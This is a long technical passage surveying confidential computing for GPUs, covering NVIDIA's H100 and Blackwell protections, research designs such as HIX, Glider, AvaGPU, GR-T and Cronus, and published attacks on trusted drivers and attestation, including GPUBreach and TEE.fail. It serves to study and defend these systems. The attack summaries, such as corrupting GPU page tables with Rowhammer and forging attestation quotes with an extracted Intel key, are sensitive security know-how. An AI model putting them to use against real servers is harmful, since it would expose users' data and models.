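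Submitting commands securely poses a bootstrapping problem because the GPU cannot read command queues in the CVM's private memory, and the CPU cannot write directly to queues in the GPU's protected region. NVIDIA's solution starts with SEC2, which accepts signed commands from shared memory. The UVM driver uses these commands to build 16 launch channels inside the protected region. Each launch channel decrypts the next group of commands into protected memory and runs it, then a paired channel returns the launch channel to the decryption step. After set-up, page table changes and other sensitive commands cross the bus only in encrypted form.

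The set-up commands contain no secrets, so signing them without encryption is reasonable. However, the queue that points to them is neither signed nor encrypted. An attacker could redirect it to different commands, but SEC2 would reject them for lack of a valid signature. The 2025 version of the study classes this as denial of service. The MLSys version treats it as more serious, stating that the exposed fields compromise confidentiality and that the manipulation partly undermines execution integrity. Neither version demonstrates an attack that makes SEC2 run forged commands.

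To clear a large block of memory, the driver divides it into smaller pieces and sends SEC2 a signed clearing command for each. After clearing the last piece, SEC2 flushes the GPU's caches. An older version of the driver used the same signing key for these commands and for the UVM set-up stage, but the newer version has a separate key for clearing. The newer version also creates an encryption key for clearing commands but does not use it. Gu and colleagues speculate that NVIDIA may plan to encrypt these commands later.

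The path used by CUDA programs carries the user's own data and code, but outsiders know the least about it. Using the modified OpenSSL library, the researchers found that the runtime uses keys for the copy engines and for SEC2. They infer that the copy engines handle weights and GPU kernel code. For the parameters and settings of each launch, they could only propose a plausible mechanism, in which SEC2 fetches and decrypts them. Users therefore have to rely on NVIDIA's claims for part of the protection.

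None of the findings gives the host the plaintext of the weights or prompts. They mainly reveal information about the computation, such as which commands run and when, though some could also be used to disturb it. The researchers reported everything to NVIDIA's product security team. Neither version of the study records a reply, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA accepts the findings or plans to encrypt the exposed fields.

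### Direct device access and Blackwell

The staging buffer exists because the CPU does not allow the GPU to access a CVM's private memory. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard for PCIe devices, can lift this restriction for a device that the guest has verified. Both the CPU and the GPU must support it. Intel's CPU support is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

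Gu and colleagues describe how a trusted component on the CPU side, the TEE security manager, works with a counterpart inside the device to authenticate the device and set up a secure channel using SPDM. The manager checks the device's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the CVM, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the device. Once accepted, the device can read and write the CVM's private memory by DMA. The hardware encrypts the PCIe traffic using a further standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE).

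On Intel processors, the TDX module (trusted software that manages the CVMs) controls which private memory the device can reach. AMD processors record each device's security status in a protected table. On both, a hardware unit that translates device addresses enforces the access limits.

This would remove the extra copy through shared memory, and the CPU would no longer have to encrypt each transfer in software. It should also close several of the gaps found on the H100, since the driver could keep its message queues in private memory instead of exposing their headers and pointers to the host. Programmers would have to make fewer decisions about which objects to encrypt.

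The driver would still have to be trusted with TDISP. The security manager and the device can establish the keys for the PCIe link, so a malicious driver might no longer have them, but it could still change the GPU's page tables and submit commands from inside the CVM. AMD describes TDISP as requiring devices "to isolate guest data and workloads from host software". This strengthens the boundary between guest and host, but it doesn't protect against a malicious driver that already runs inside the guest.

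Direct access also lets a faulty GPU reach the CVM's private memory, whereas a staging buffer limits it to the shared part. TDX Connect therefore requires the user to include the device in the CVM's TCB.

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper, has hardware support for TDISP and IDE. Its other main change is that it encrypts NVLink traffic in jobs that need several GPUs. Hopper's mode for such jobs, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs of a server to one CVM and leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance reasons. Blackwell's encryption does not change how much the driver must be trusted, since an attacker who takes over the driver in a CVM with eight GPUs still exposes the data on all of them.

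### Deployment in 2026

NVIDIA has extended its confidential mode beyond the original H100. An August 2025 release added support for several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU. NVIDIA's article on hardware-rooted security lists the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300 as Blackwell products that support the mode. The two HGX systems can connect up to eight GPUs over encrypted NVLink. For the next generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single security domain.

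Direct access has lagged behind the hardware for it. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, updated in August 2025, describes TDISP and IDE in one passage as an option on Blackwell with compatible CPUs, firmware and drivers, but in another as something for the future. Gu and colleagues cite the later release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, in which both Hopper and Blackwell supported only encrypted transfers through staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and its developers planned to add further parts in later versions.

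Tests from spring 2026 suggest that staging buffers were still the normal method. NVIDIA's benchmark used driver 595.71.05, released on 28 April 2026 (NVIDIA, *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, 2026). The host ran Linux 6.17, which predates the new PCIe support, though NVIDIA could have added it separately. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000 and found that most of the slowdown in serving language models came from the connection between the CVM and the GPU rather than from computation on the GPU. A user who wants direct access should therefore check that their combination of CPU, GPU, firmware, driver and operating system supports it.

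### HIX and ACAI

Researchers had moved GPU control into a TEE before NVIDIA did. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presented a design called HIX. Intel SGX could protect a process from the operating system, but it could not give that process exclusive control of a GPU. HIX adds this ability by changing the CPU and the PCIe hardware, but not the GPU.

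The main functions of the driver run in a "GPU enclave", a protected process separate from the application's own enclave. New processor instructions record which enclave owns the GPU and the addresses where the GPU's registers appear. When software tries to access those addresses, the CPU checks that the request comes from the owner and that the address translation matches the record. The PCIe controller also rejects the operating system's attempts to redirect the GPU's traffic. If an attacker forcibly stops the GPU enclave, the hardware keeps the GPU locked until the machine is powered off and restarted, which clears the data.

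An application encrypts the requests it sends to the GPU enclave. The application, the GPU enclave and the GPU all share a key, so the application can encrypt its data once, and the GPU can copy it directly from shared memory and decrypt it with a GPU kernel. Because the GPU enclave also has the key, the application has to trust it much as an H100 user trusts NVIDIA's kernel driver. HIX is strictly speaking a split design, since a small part of the driver stays in the untrusted operating system, but that part only provides services such as assigning virtual addresses, and users still have to trust practically all the code that controls the GPU.

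The H100 arrangement puts the driver and the application in a single CVM. Separating them has the advantage that a bug in the application does not automatically give an attacker control of the driver. But one GPU enclave can serve several applications and has a key for each, so an attacker who takes over the enclave could read every application's data.

HIX is also weaker against physical attacks. The GPU has no protected memory or built-in encryption engine, and Jang and colleagues exclude attackers who physically read its memory or inject traffic on the PCIe bus. They tested HIX with an older NVIDIA card, an open-source driver and an emulation of the new CPU features. The average slowdown was 26.8% on a set of standard programs. Because HIX requires new CPU hardware, an operator could not install it on existing servers.

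ACAI, published in 2024, applies the trusted-driver model to Arm CCA. Like NVIDIA's design, it places the accelerator's software in a confidential virtual machine (CVM). However, Wang and colleagues class the H100 as an accelerator-type design, because the GPU itself controls the protected environment, and ACAI as a host-type design, because trusted software on the CPU controls it. That software consists of Arm's Realm Management Monitor, which manages the CVMs, and a more privileged monitor in the firmware. ACAI also uses PCIe link encryption and a hardware root of trust, a component built into the accelerator that anchors its attestation. The design is meant for any accelerator with these features, not just one GPU family.

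## How a trusted driver can be attacked

NVIDIA's confidential mode, HIX and ACAI all rely on a driver that no attacker has taken over. But the driver constantly processes input from the host, the GPU and other programs in the same CVM. If it mishandles any of this input, an attacker can gain the driver's privileges without defeating the CPU's memory protection. An attacker can also, without compromising the driver, forge the attestation that should show the user which driver is running.

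### Attacks from the host

A CVM gets its list of devices from the hypervisor. As the guest's operating system starts, it reads each device's identity and the size and location of its registers, then chooses a matching driver. A malicious hypervisor can report a device that does not exist, so that the guest loads an old driver with known flaws. Even if the guest loads the correct driver, the hypervisor can give it values that no real GPU would produce. Attestation comes too late to prevent these attacks, because the GPU driver must be running before anyone can request the GPU's report.

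The host can change anything in the shared buffers at any time, including the plaintext headers and pointers that the H100's driver has to process. If a driver reads a message's length from shared memory, checks that it is within bounds, and reads it again when copying the message, the host can change the length between the two reads. Programmers prevent this by copying the data to private memory and checking the copy. Gu and colleagues observed that the H100's driver copies each reply from the GSP into private memory, then verifies a checksum and the integrity of the encrypted contents before decrypting them.

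Interrupts also pass through the hypervisor. A malicious hypervisor can deliver an interrupt when no GPU event has occurred, and a driver that assumes every interrupt follows a real event may then read a buffer that the GPU has not filled. Gu and colleagues cite Heckler and WeSee among the known attacks on CVMs. In these two 2024 studies, Schlüter and colleagues used malicious interrupts to break the CVM's protection. Both studies targeted the CVM in general rather than a GPU driver.

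### Attacks through the GPU and its memory

The driver reads many values that the GPU writes, such as replies to commands and reports of memory faults. These values are unsafe if a program running on the GPU can change them, even though a user who trusts the driver normally trusts the GPU as well.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such an attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. The attacker needed only permission to run ordinary CUDA programs. The attack begins with Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which rapid, repeated access to some rows of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. The researchers used it to corrupt page tables in GPU memory, which let their program rewrite its own page tables and access all of the GPU's memory. They first had to find usable memory locations, which took about three hours each. The corruption then took less than 20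 seconds.

With this access, they stole secret keys from another program that used NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant cryptography, succeeding in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also changed a single instruction in another NVIDIA library, which reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%.

The last stage of the attack crossed from the GPU to the CPU. The computer's IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can access, confined the GPU to the driver's own buffers. But the driver used values from those buffers without checking them. False values made it overwrite memory elsewhere in the operating system's kernel, which gave the attacker full control of the machine. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver did this. In some of these places, NVIDIA's programmers had written checks, but only for debugging, and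 released versions of the driver leave them out.

Earlier research had shown that a malicious device could attack an operating system despite an IOMMU. Thunderclap, for example, used custom hardware attached to the victim's computer. GPUBreach needs no special hardware, but the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs flipped bits, must be off, as it was by default at two cloud providers that offered this type of GPU. For the last stage, the attacker must also know where the kernel is in memory, which GPUBreach assumes is possible by other means. The paper confirmed the driver flaws in versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and on two other NVIDIA GPUs, where it simulated the bit flips.

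Nobody has shown that GPUBreach works against a GPU in confidential mode, and Lin and colleagues list whether it would as unknown. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory, for which they knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack. Its compute units also lose access to outside memory once they have used the protected region, which should obstruct the attack's last stage. However, the shared-address feature that the attack uses to position page tables is available in confidential mode. If a similar attack succeeded, the attacker would control the guest rather than the host, but the guest holds the user's data.

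### Attacks from other software in the guest

Every program that uses the GPU sends requests to the kernel driver, for example to allocate memory. A malformed request can trigger a flaw in the driver.

Hu, Tang and colleagues studied this kind of attack in the drivers for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. Their technique, PhantomMap, presented at the NDSS symposium in 2026, exploits weaknesses in how these drivers map memory, particularly their failure to validate the physical addresses they map. These weaknesses let an attacker with a limited memory bug read and write physical memory. The researchers built 15 working exploits from publicly known vulnerabilities. The weaknesses are specific to Mali, and the researchers attacked ordinary mobile drivers, not a driver for a GPU in confidential mode. Their result still shows how much damage a small flaw can do when it reaches the code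 that controls page tables.

An attacker who cannot run a program in the guest may still be able to supply a GPU kernel, or an input that an existing GPU kernel mishandles. *GHost in the Shell* (Roh, Choi and colleagues) exploits Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), which lets GPU kernels use the ordinary memory of the CPU program that launched them. Recent NVIDIA drivers enable HMM by default. On an RTX 4060 with driver version 570, malicious code on the GPU found and changed data that controlled the CPU program's execution. The attack took over PyTorch, a machine learning framework, and the Chrome browser's graphics process.

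The researchers planted the vulnerable GPU kernel in PyTorch themselves. They also had to build the malicious one into Chrome, because the browser does not let websites run CUDA code. The experiments therefore show what a flawed GPU kernel could lead to, but not that PyTorch or Chrome contains one.

The attack took control of an application, not of the driver or the operating system. However, the application can send requests to the driver, so an attacker could then exploit a driver flaw. Roh and colleagues describe this step but did not carry it out, and they did not test a GPU in confidential mode. The H100 cannot directly access the CVM's private memory, so the attack would work only if the driver moved the relevant pages to the GPU.

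### How attestation justifies trust in the driver

A remote user cannot inspect the driver and has to rely on attestation. The evidence comes from several places:

| What the user needs to know | Evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware | The GPU's signed report | A program in the CVM or a remote service |
| The CVM started with the expected software | The CPU's signed report | The user or a remote service |
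| The guest loaded the expected driver | Hashes of the driver's files, included in the CPU's report | The user or a remote service |
| This GPU belongs to this CVM | The GPU's report, tied to the CPU's report | The user or a remote service, relying on software in the CVM |

The GPU derives the key that signs its report from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The report also identifies a driver version, but this is not evidence about the driver itself, because an altered driver that loaded NVIDIA's genuine firmware could still obtain a valid GPU report.

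Evidence about the driver therefore has to come from the CPU's side. *PAL*M* explains that on Intel processors, the TDX module measures the CVM when the host creates it. The CPU produces a report covering this measurement, the TDX module itself and any data the CVM adds later. An SGX enclave then turns the report into a signed "quote" that a remote user can check.

The initial measurement may not include a driver that the guest loads from disk afterwards. Measured boot fills this gap by having each stage of start-up record a hash of the next before running it. If the chain stops before the driver's files, the user learns only that the right operating system loaded some driver.

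To connect the two reports, a verifier inside the CVM first sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. The GPU's signed answer shows that its report is new. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the GPU's report then goes into the user-data field of the TDX quote, so that one signature covers both. *C8s* also combines the GPU's evidence with the CPU's in one report for each server. Both methods work only if the software in the CVM queried the right GPU, and only the CPU's signature proves that this software is genuine.

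### Forged attestation in TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* what happens when an attacker can forge that signature. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and records the traffic. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used repeated ciphertexts to recover a secret Intel key from a server that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

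The researchers extracted the provisioning certification key. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), Intel issues a certificate that binds this key to a particular machine, and users rely on that certificate when they verify a TDX quote. With the key, the researchers could sign a convincing quote for any software, even software running without protection.

The researchers tested the consequences on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, then ran a notebook server and a language model interface outside any TEE while passing the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. The extracted keys were Intel's, and the researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU or break its encryption, so SecurityWeek's report that the keys can be used to compromise NVIDIA's system is true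 only indirectly.

An operator with a forged quote describing the approved driver could run an altered driver that copies out every prompt and model weight. A nonce would not necessarily reveal this, because the operator could forward it to the distant GPU and return that GPU's answer.

An attacker can also use the device to steal secrets without forging anything. Chuang and colleagues used it to recover signing keys from a program inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor does not hide the traffic on the memory bus.

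### Updates, hardening and measured boot

**Driver updates** fix flaws that someone has already found. Patching the publicly known bugs would have removed the starting points of the PhantomMap exploits, but attackers could still have exploited the weak mapping code through another bug. Hu and colleagues therefore changed the mapping code and measured little slowdown on Google's Pixel 6 and 7 phones. In a CVM, users also have to stop accepting the old driver's measurements after an update, or the operator could start the vulnerable version again. Updating the GPU driver does not repair flaws in the CPU's protection, such as those behind the interrupt attacks. Those flaws may need new firmware or microcode.

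It is unclear whether a corrected driver exists for GPUBreach. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the researchers informed NVIDIA in November 2025 and that the company may update its security guidance, but it mentions no corrected driver.

**Hardening** is meant to keep the driver safe even when its input is malicious. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat all data from the GPU as untrusted, copy it to a separate buffer and check it before use. This would stop an attack from spreading from the GPU to the operating system, although programs on the GPU could still attack one another. The same checks would help against a hostile host, which can also write to shared buffers. Whoever builds the guest can guard against false devices by leaving out unnecessary drivers and rejecting unexpected hardware.

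The driver could also protect page tables from corruption by keeping them away from program data, so that an attacker has no neighbouring rows to use. Turning on ECC also helps, but it slows the GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. Some Rowhammer attacks on CPU memory have flipped enough bits at once to defeat ECC.

Roh and colleagues propose a defence called SHELL against their own attack. A modified compiler identifies the memory that an application intends to share with the GPU, and the driver refuses to move any other memory to the GPU. This keeps the attack from spreading to the application's private data, although an attacker can still exploit a GPU kernel. In tests, a program that processes climate data ran 0.9% slower with SHELL. The driver took 12.1% longer to handle each page fault, which occurs when a GPU kernel requests memory not yet on the GPU.

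Measured boot addresses substitution, since an operator cannot install an altered or outdated driver without changing the measurements, but it does not protect against flaws in the genuine driver. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a network that repeats attestation while servers are running and marks a server offline if a check fails. This should detect a restart with different software, but not necessarily a takeover in memory.

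### Who has to prevent physical attacks

None of these measures prevents the TEE.fail attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, says physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. A software fix may not be possible anyway. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a microcode update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory.

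Intel and AMD exclude more physical attacks than a reader of the GPU literature might expect. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may have physical access to the host and its memory, and exclude only sophisticated attacks such as probing inside a chip's package. Intel and AMD both exclude the TEE.fail device, although it does not require anything that difficult.

Rezabek (2026) explains that users of an ordinary cloud trust the provider to prevent physical tampering, and that commercial agreements may back up that trust. This arrangement fails in networks where anyone can contribute a server that passes attestation, because the operator may be the attacker.

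One remedy is to add evidence of who has physical custody of the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, argues that people often confuse physical custody with memory encryption and software measurement. Intel says that owners can use their platform certificates to identify the machines they control. According to Rezabek, Microsoft's and Google's clouds already provide partial evidence of a CVM's origin. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which users accept only specific CPUs known to be in secure locations. A key stolen from any other machine would then be useless for forging a quote. Users would still have to trust the staff at the approved locations.

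## Trusting part of the driver: split drivers and recorded sessions

A confidential job doesn't need much of the code in a trusted driver, yet a flaw in any of that code can expose the job's data. *Minimum Viable Device Drivers for ARM TrustZone* (2021) explains why the extra code exists. An ordinary driver continually tunes the device for speed (a memory card driver may adjust its settings every second), supports features such as power saving and hot-plugging, and shares the device between many programs. A program inside a TEE usually needs only simple functions. Its developer can port the whole driver, copy only the functions the program needs, or split the driver and protect only the security-sensitive part.

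Recording removes even more code from the TEE. The full driver runs once in a safe place, and the TEE later replays the recorded instructions to the GPU without a driver.

### How to split a driver

A designer lists the driver's functions and asks what an attacker who controlled each one could do to another program's data or results. Any function that would let the attacker compromise either goes into the trusted part. Writing page tables belongs there because of page aliasing. Choosing where a program's buffers go within its own memory can stay outside it, because a bad choice harms only that program.

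The designer then defines the calls that the untrusted part may make to the trusted part. The trusted part must check every argument, which is easier if there are few calls and each does something simple, such as mapping one page. The hardware must also stop the untrusted part from bypassing these calls.

*Fortress* (2023), a design for protecting the peripherals of small connected devices, applies this method by hand to the driver of an audio interface. The trusted part maps the device's registers, reads and writes data, and manages the DMA buffers. Clock and power management are left in the untrusted part as "non-sensitive operations". Leaving them there may be reasonable for a microphone, but the AvaGPU experiments below show that it is unsafe for a GPU.

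The table compares how two GPU designs, Glider and AvaGPU, divide the work.

| Driver function | Possible harm | Glider | AvaGPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialising the GPU | Unsafe settings or firmware | Trusted part | Outside the trusted part, but covered by secure boot |
| Mapping memory | Page aliasing | Trusted part | Trusted part checks each change |
| Submitting commands | Unauthorised copies, delays | Untrusted library, within memory limits set by the trusted part | Trusted part controls the buffer that the GPU reads |
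| Setting clock frequencies | Faults, delays, hardware damage | Trusted part | Trusted part checks each request |
| Managing buffers within a program's own memory | Harm to that program only | Untrusted library | Untrusted for ordinary jobs, trusted for protected jobs |

### Glider: a small device kernel and an untrusted library

*Glider*'s trusted device kernel controls which application's resource management library can use the GPU at any given time. During its turn, a library places its own ring buffer in memory, fills it with commands and starts the GPU. When the turn ends, the device kernel blocks further commands, waits for the GPU to finish, saves the library's register values, resets the command processor and flushes the caches.

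This arrangement requires three hardware properties:

- **Memory isolation.** An IOMMU has to limit the GPU's access to main memory, and the GPU itself has to keep one program's device memory separate from another's.
- **Harmless controls.** The registers and instructions that a library uses must not affect isolation. The register that starts a job, for example, must not also be able to move a memory boundary.
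- **Attributable interrupts.** The device kernel must be able to tell which library an interrupt belongs to. This is easy if only one library uses the GPU at a time.

If the hardware lacks one of these properties, more code has to stay in the trusted part. Glider's designers had this problem with display settings. Changing a screen's resolution requires setting voltages, frequencies and clocks in several parts of the GPU, and they could not be sure that an untrusted library would do so without damaging the device. They kept this code in the device kernel, where it makes up about half of the kernel's code. A server GPU without a display might not need it.

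Glider is based on existing Linux drivers, with a full version for an AMD Radeon HD 6450 and a proof of concept for an Intel Ivy Bridge GPU. It reduced the trusted code from 55,000 lines to 36,000 on the Radeon and from 39,000 to 24,000 on the Intel GPU. The counts for the original drivers exclude code for other GPU models to make the comparison fair.

The interface shrank much more, from 56 calls to nine on the Radeon and from 68 to seven on the Intel GPU. Seven of the Radeon's nine calls serve the libraries by starting a library, mapping and unmapping pages, allocating and releasing device memory, accessing a register, and setting the display mode. The other two let a scheduler grant and withdraw access to the GPU. The register call checks each request against a list of permitted registers. Giving libraries direct access to registers would make this call unnecessary, but the CPU can protect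 registers only in whole pages, and each page contains hundreds of them, including some that are unsafe to expose.

Glider multiplied large matrices about as fast as the original driver. It multiplied small ones faster because an application can call its own library without switching into the operating system's kernel. However, the library repeatedly checks memory for signs of an interrupt, which raised CPU use from 53.7% to 75.3% in one graphics test and from 41.7% to 71.6% in another. Transferring the GPU from one library to another took 42 microseconds.

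Inside a CVM, the same split could protect one program's GPU data from other programs, but not from a compromised guest operating system, which contains the device kernel. Glider also cannot interrupt a running GPU kernel, so a program that never finishes can prevent others from using the GPU.

### AvaGPU: protecting the deadline as well as the data

*Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) presents AvaGPU, which is designed for machines such as self-driving cars, where detecting a pedestrian too late is as dangerous as not detecting the pedestrian at all. AvaGPU is meant to finish protected jobs correctly and on time even if an attacker controls the main operating system.

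AvaGPU uses Arm TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal world for the ordinary operating system and a secure world that the normal world cannot access. A full driver remains in the normal world. The secure world contains a reduced driver that manages memory and command buffers. The reduced driver operates the GPU by replaying recorded register accesses and inserting current values such as buffer addresses.

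AvaGPU uses stage-2 translation, a second set of page tables beneath the operating system's own, to prevent the normal-world driver from bypassing the reduced driver. These tables make the GPU's page tables and registers read-only for the normal world. The normal-world driver can still read the GPU's page tables at full speed, which matters because most accesses are reads. To change an entry, it must send a request to the secure world, which rejects any mapping that points into secure memory. The normal-world driver writes commands to its own buffer, and the secure world copies them in batches to the buffer that the GPU reads.

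The reduced driver has 5,331 lines of code, compared with about 46,000 in NVIDIA's original for this GPU. With the scheduler and memory protection, AvaGPU adds 7,301 lines to the TCB.

**Scheduling.** The CPU and GPU normally have separate schedulers. The GPU's scheduler has no information about which CPU task a job belongs to, so an urgent job can wait behind an unimportant one. In AvaGPU, each GPU job inherits the priority of the CPU task that submitted it. While the CPU is in the secure world, secure GPU jobs go first. A timer that the normal world cannot control triggers the switch between worlds.

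**Preemption.** Priority helps little if the GPU is busy with a long job, and mainstream GPUs don't let software pause one. AvaGPU's compiler therefore inserts checks for a flag into every GPU kernel. When the scheduler sets the flag, the GPU kernel saves its registers and exits, then later resumes from the same point. The compiler also limits each job to the number of threads the GPU can run at once, because threads waiting in the hardware's queue could not respond to the flag.

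An attacker might remove these checks from a GPU kernel. To prevent this, the secure world makes the code read-only before verifying its signature and loading it, so that the attacker can't change the code after verification. An attacker could also exploit a bug in a correctly signed GPU kernel to skip the checks while it runs. AvaGPU detects this indirectly through progress checkpoints in the protected job. If the job misses a checkpoint, the secure world stops the unresponsive GPU kernel and suspends other normal-world jobs until the protected job has finished.

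More checkpoints reveal an attack sooner but slow the job down. Suppose a job takes time *e* without checkpoints and has a deadline *d*. It has *n* checkpoints that each cost time *c*, and the longest gap between them is *g*. The job can recover from one detected delay if

*e* + *g* + *nc* ≤ *d*.

The total load, which is the sum of (*e* + *nc*)/*d* over all tasks, must also not exceed a limit *U*. AvaGPU searches for the checkpoint positions that satisfy both conditions with the lowest total overhead. For example, take a 30 ms GPU job with a 45 ms deadline and checkpoints that take 0.1 ms each. With a single checkpoint at the end, the worst case is 30 + 30 + 0.1 = 60.1 ms, which misses the deadline. With a checkpoint every 10 ms, the worst case is 30 + 10 + 0.3 = 40.3 ms. The load is then 30.3/45, or about 67%, just below the 69% limit that the researchers used.

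AvaGPU was tested on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles whose GPU shares memory with the CPU. In one experiment, the attacker reduced the GPU's clock frequency from 1.3 GHz to 115 MHz while three drone applications were running, each with a 50 ms deadline. Object detection slowed from 10.6 ms to 56.2 ms, and the applications missed 85% of their deadlines. With AvaGPU, the secure world refused the frequency change. Object detection took 12.3 ms, and the applications met their deadlines.

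In another experiment, malicious GPU kernels skipped their preemption checks while Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, was tracking objects. Average tracking time rose from 48 ms to 339 ms, past the 250 ms deadline. With AvaGPU, it was 57 ms.

Protection slowed GPU benchmarks by about 16% on average, mainly because of checking for preemption and saving registers. CPU programs slowed by 2.25%. The guarantee holds only if developers have the source code of every GPU program and know how long a protected job can take. Protected jobs also have to trust one another, although a prototype that removed this assumption increased the overhead by only 0.82 percentage points. On a discrete GPU, the designers would also have to prevent malicious PCIe settings.

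### GR-T: recording the driver and replaying its work

Splitting a GPU driver takes a lot of work. Glider's designers changed 49 files for the Radeon alone and say the main difficulty was understanding the existing driver. *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021), an early version of the GR-T work, adds that GPU code moved into a TEE is likely to bring vulnerabilities with it. Park and Lin instead keep both the kernel driver and the runtime out of the TEE.

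The method works because a neural network usually performs the same sequence of GPU jobs for every input. A developer runs the network once with the full GPU software and records everything that passes between CPU and GPU: register accesses, interrupts, and memory contents such as commands and GPU kernels. Later, a program in the TEE places new input in the right buffers and replays the recording. This replayer is about 30 KB, while the runtime for Arm's Mali GPUs alone is 48 MB.

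A recording works reliably only on the GPU model that produced it. Even GPUs of the same family can differ in page table format or core count, and the runtime compiles code for a specific core count. Phones use around 80 GPU models, too many for most developers to own. Recording on the user's phone would avoid this problem, but the phone's operating system is untrusted.

*Safe and Practical GPU Computation in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2023) describes the final form of GR-T, in which the GPU software runs in the cloud and controls the phone's GPU over the internet. Each register access goes to the phone's TEE, which performs it on the GPU and returns the result. The cloud records the exchange, signs the recording and sends it to the phone. The phone can then run that neural network without the cloud.

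Without further measures, recording would be extremely slow. Even a tiny network for recognising handwritten digits needs about 2,800 register accesses, which took almost two minutes over a simulated mobile connection. GR-T reduces the delay in three ways:

1. It queues register accesses and sends them in batches. Most accesses are reads whose results the driver needs later, so GR-T represents each missing value by a symbol until the driver has to know it.
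2. It predicts the results of a batch if the last three identical batches all returned the same values. The driver continues with the prediction while the real answer is on its way. If the prediction is wrong, both sides restart and replay the log up to the error.
3. It transfers only commands, GPU kernels and page tables, without the network's data. The GPU's results are then meaningless, which does no harm because the recording needs only the sequence of operations.

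Park and Lin tested six image-recognition networks on a development board with a Mali G71 GPU. For the digit-recognition network, the number of times the driver had to wait for the phone fell from 2,837 to 65. Recording took an average of 18 seconds over simulated Wi-Fi and 30 seconds over a simulated mobile connection. Without these measures, it took 52 to 423 seconds over Wi-Fi. No prediction was wrong in 1,000 recordings of each network.

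Replay was 25% faster on average than running the same networks with the normal GPU software outside the TEE, because it skips most of that software's work. The gain was greatest for the digit network, which took 4.8 ms instead of 15.2 ms. One larger network ran 3% slower with replay.

#### Who has to trust the recording

The phone's user has to trust the cloud service and its GPU software to produce a correct recording. GR-T assumes that the TEE verifies the cloud's virtual machine by attestation before connecting, and the replayer accepts only recordings that the cloud has signed. The cloud never receives the user's input or the neural network's weights, although the encrypted traffic may reveal the type of neural network.

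The 2021 version concludes from this that the recording service does not need to run in a TEE. That argument covers secrecy during recording but not the later use of the recording on private data. A compromised cloud could sign a recording that makes the GPU produce wrong answers. Since the recording includes GPU kernels and page tables, it might also make the GPU copy data to memory that the phone's operating system can read. GR-T treats the driver as partially trusted because the user relies on it to produce the recording but never gives it private data.

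#### Which workloads fit

The method suits neural networks whose sequence of jobs is fixed and does not depend on intermediate results. It does not suit programs that decide at run time which GPU kernel to launch next. A language model would probably need extra work, because the text it processes grows with every word it generates, which can change the size of each job. Memory limits the method too, because TrustZone devices usually reserve little secure memory, and both recording and replay need as much as the network itself. Each phone also needs an internet connection to make its own recording of each network, because the cloud does not reuse recordings for other phones.

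### Cronus: separating one driver from another

A server may contain several kinds of accelerator, each with its own large driver. If all the drivers run in one secure operating system, a flaw in any of them can expose every user's data, even data that never reaches that driver's accelerator. *CRONUS* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by giving each accelerator a separate partition of the secure world. Each partition contains a small operating system, the complete driver for one device, and the protected programs that use the device.

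A job that needs both the CPU and a GPU runs across two partitions, which communicate through shared secure memory. The CPU side can submit a series of requests without waiting for each reply. The untrusted operating system cannot access the shared memory, so it cannot read, reorder or replay these requests. Before the two sides exchange data, each job verifies the partition it is about to use, so an attacker cannot crash a partition and substitute a malicious one.

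Jiang and colleagues tested Cronus with an NVIDIA GTX 2080 and a neural network accelerator. Computation took up to 7.1% longer than without protection. If a driver crashed, Cronus restarted only that driver's partition, which took hundreds of milliseconds, whereas rebooting the whole machine would have taken minutes. Several programs sharing one accelerator achieved up to 63.4% more throughput than a single program using it alone.

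Cronus belongs to the trusted-driver level because anyone who uses the GPU relies on its entire driver, though they do not have to trust the driver of any other accelerator. Users who share a GPU also share its driver, so an attacker who takes over that driver can reach all their data. Jiang and colleagues exclude malicious code in a user's own trusted partitions from their threat model, along with denial of service and physical attacks.

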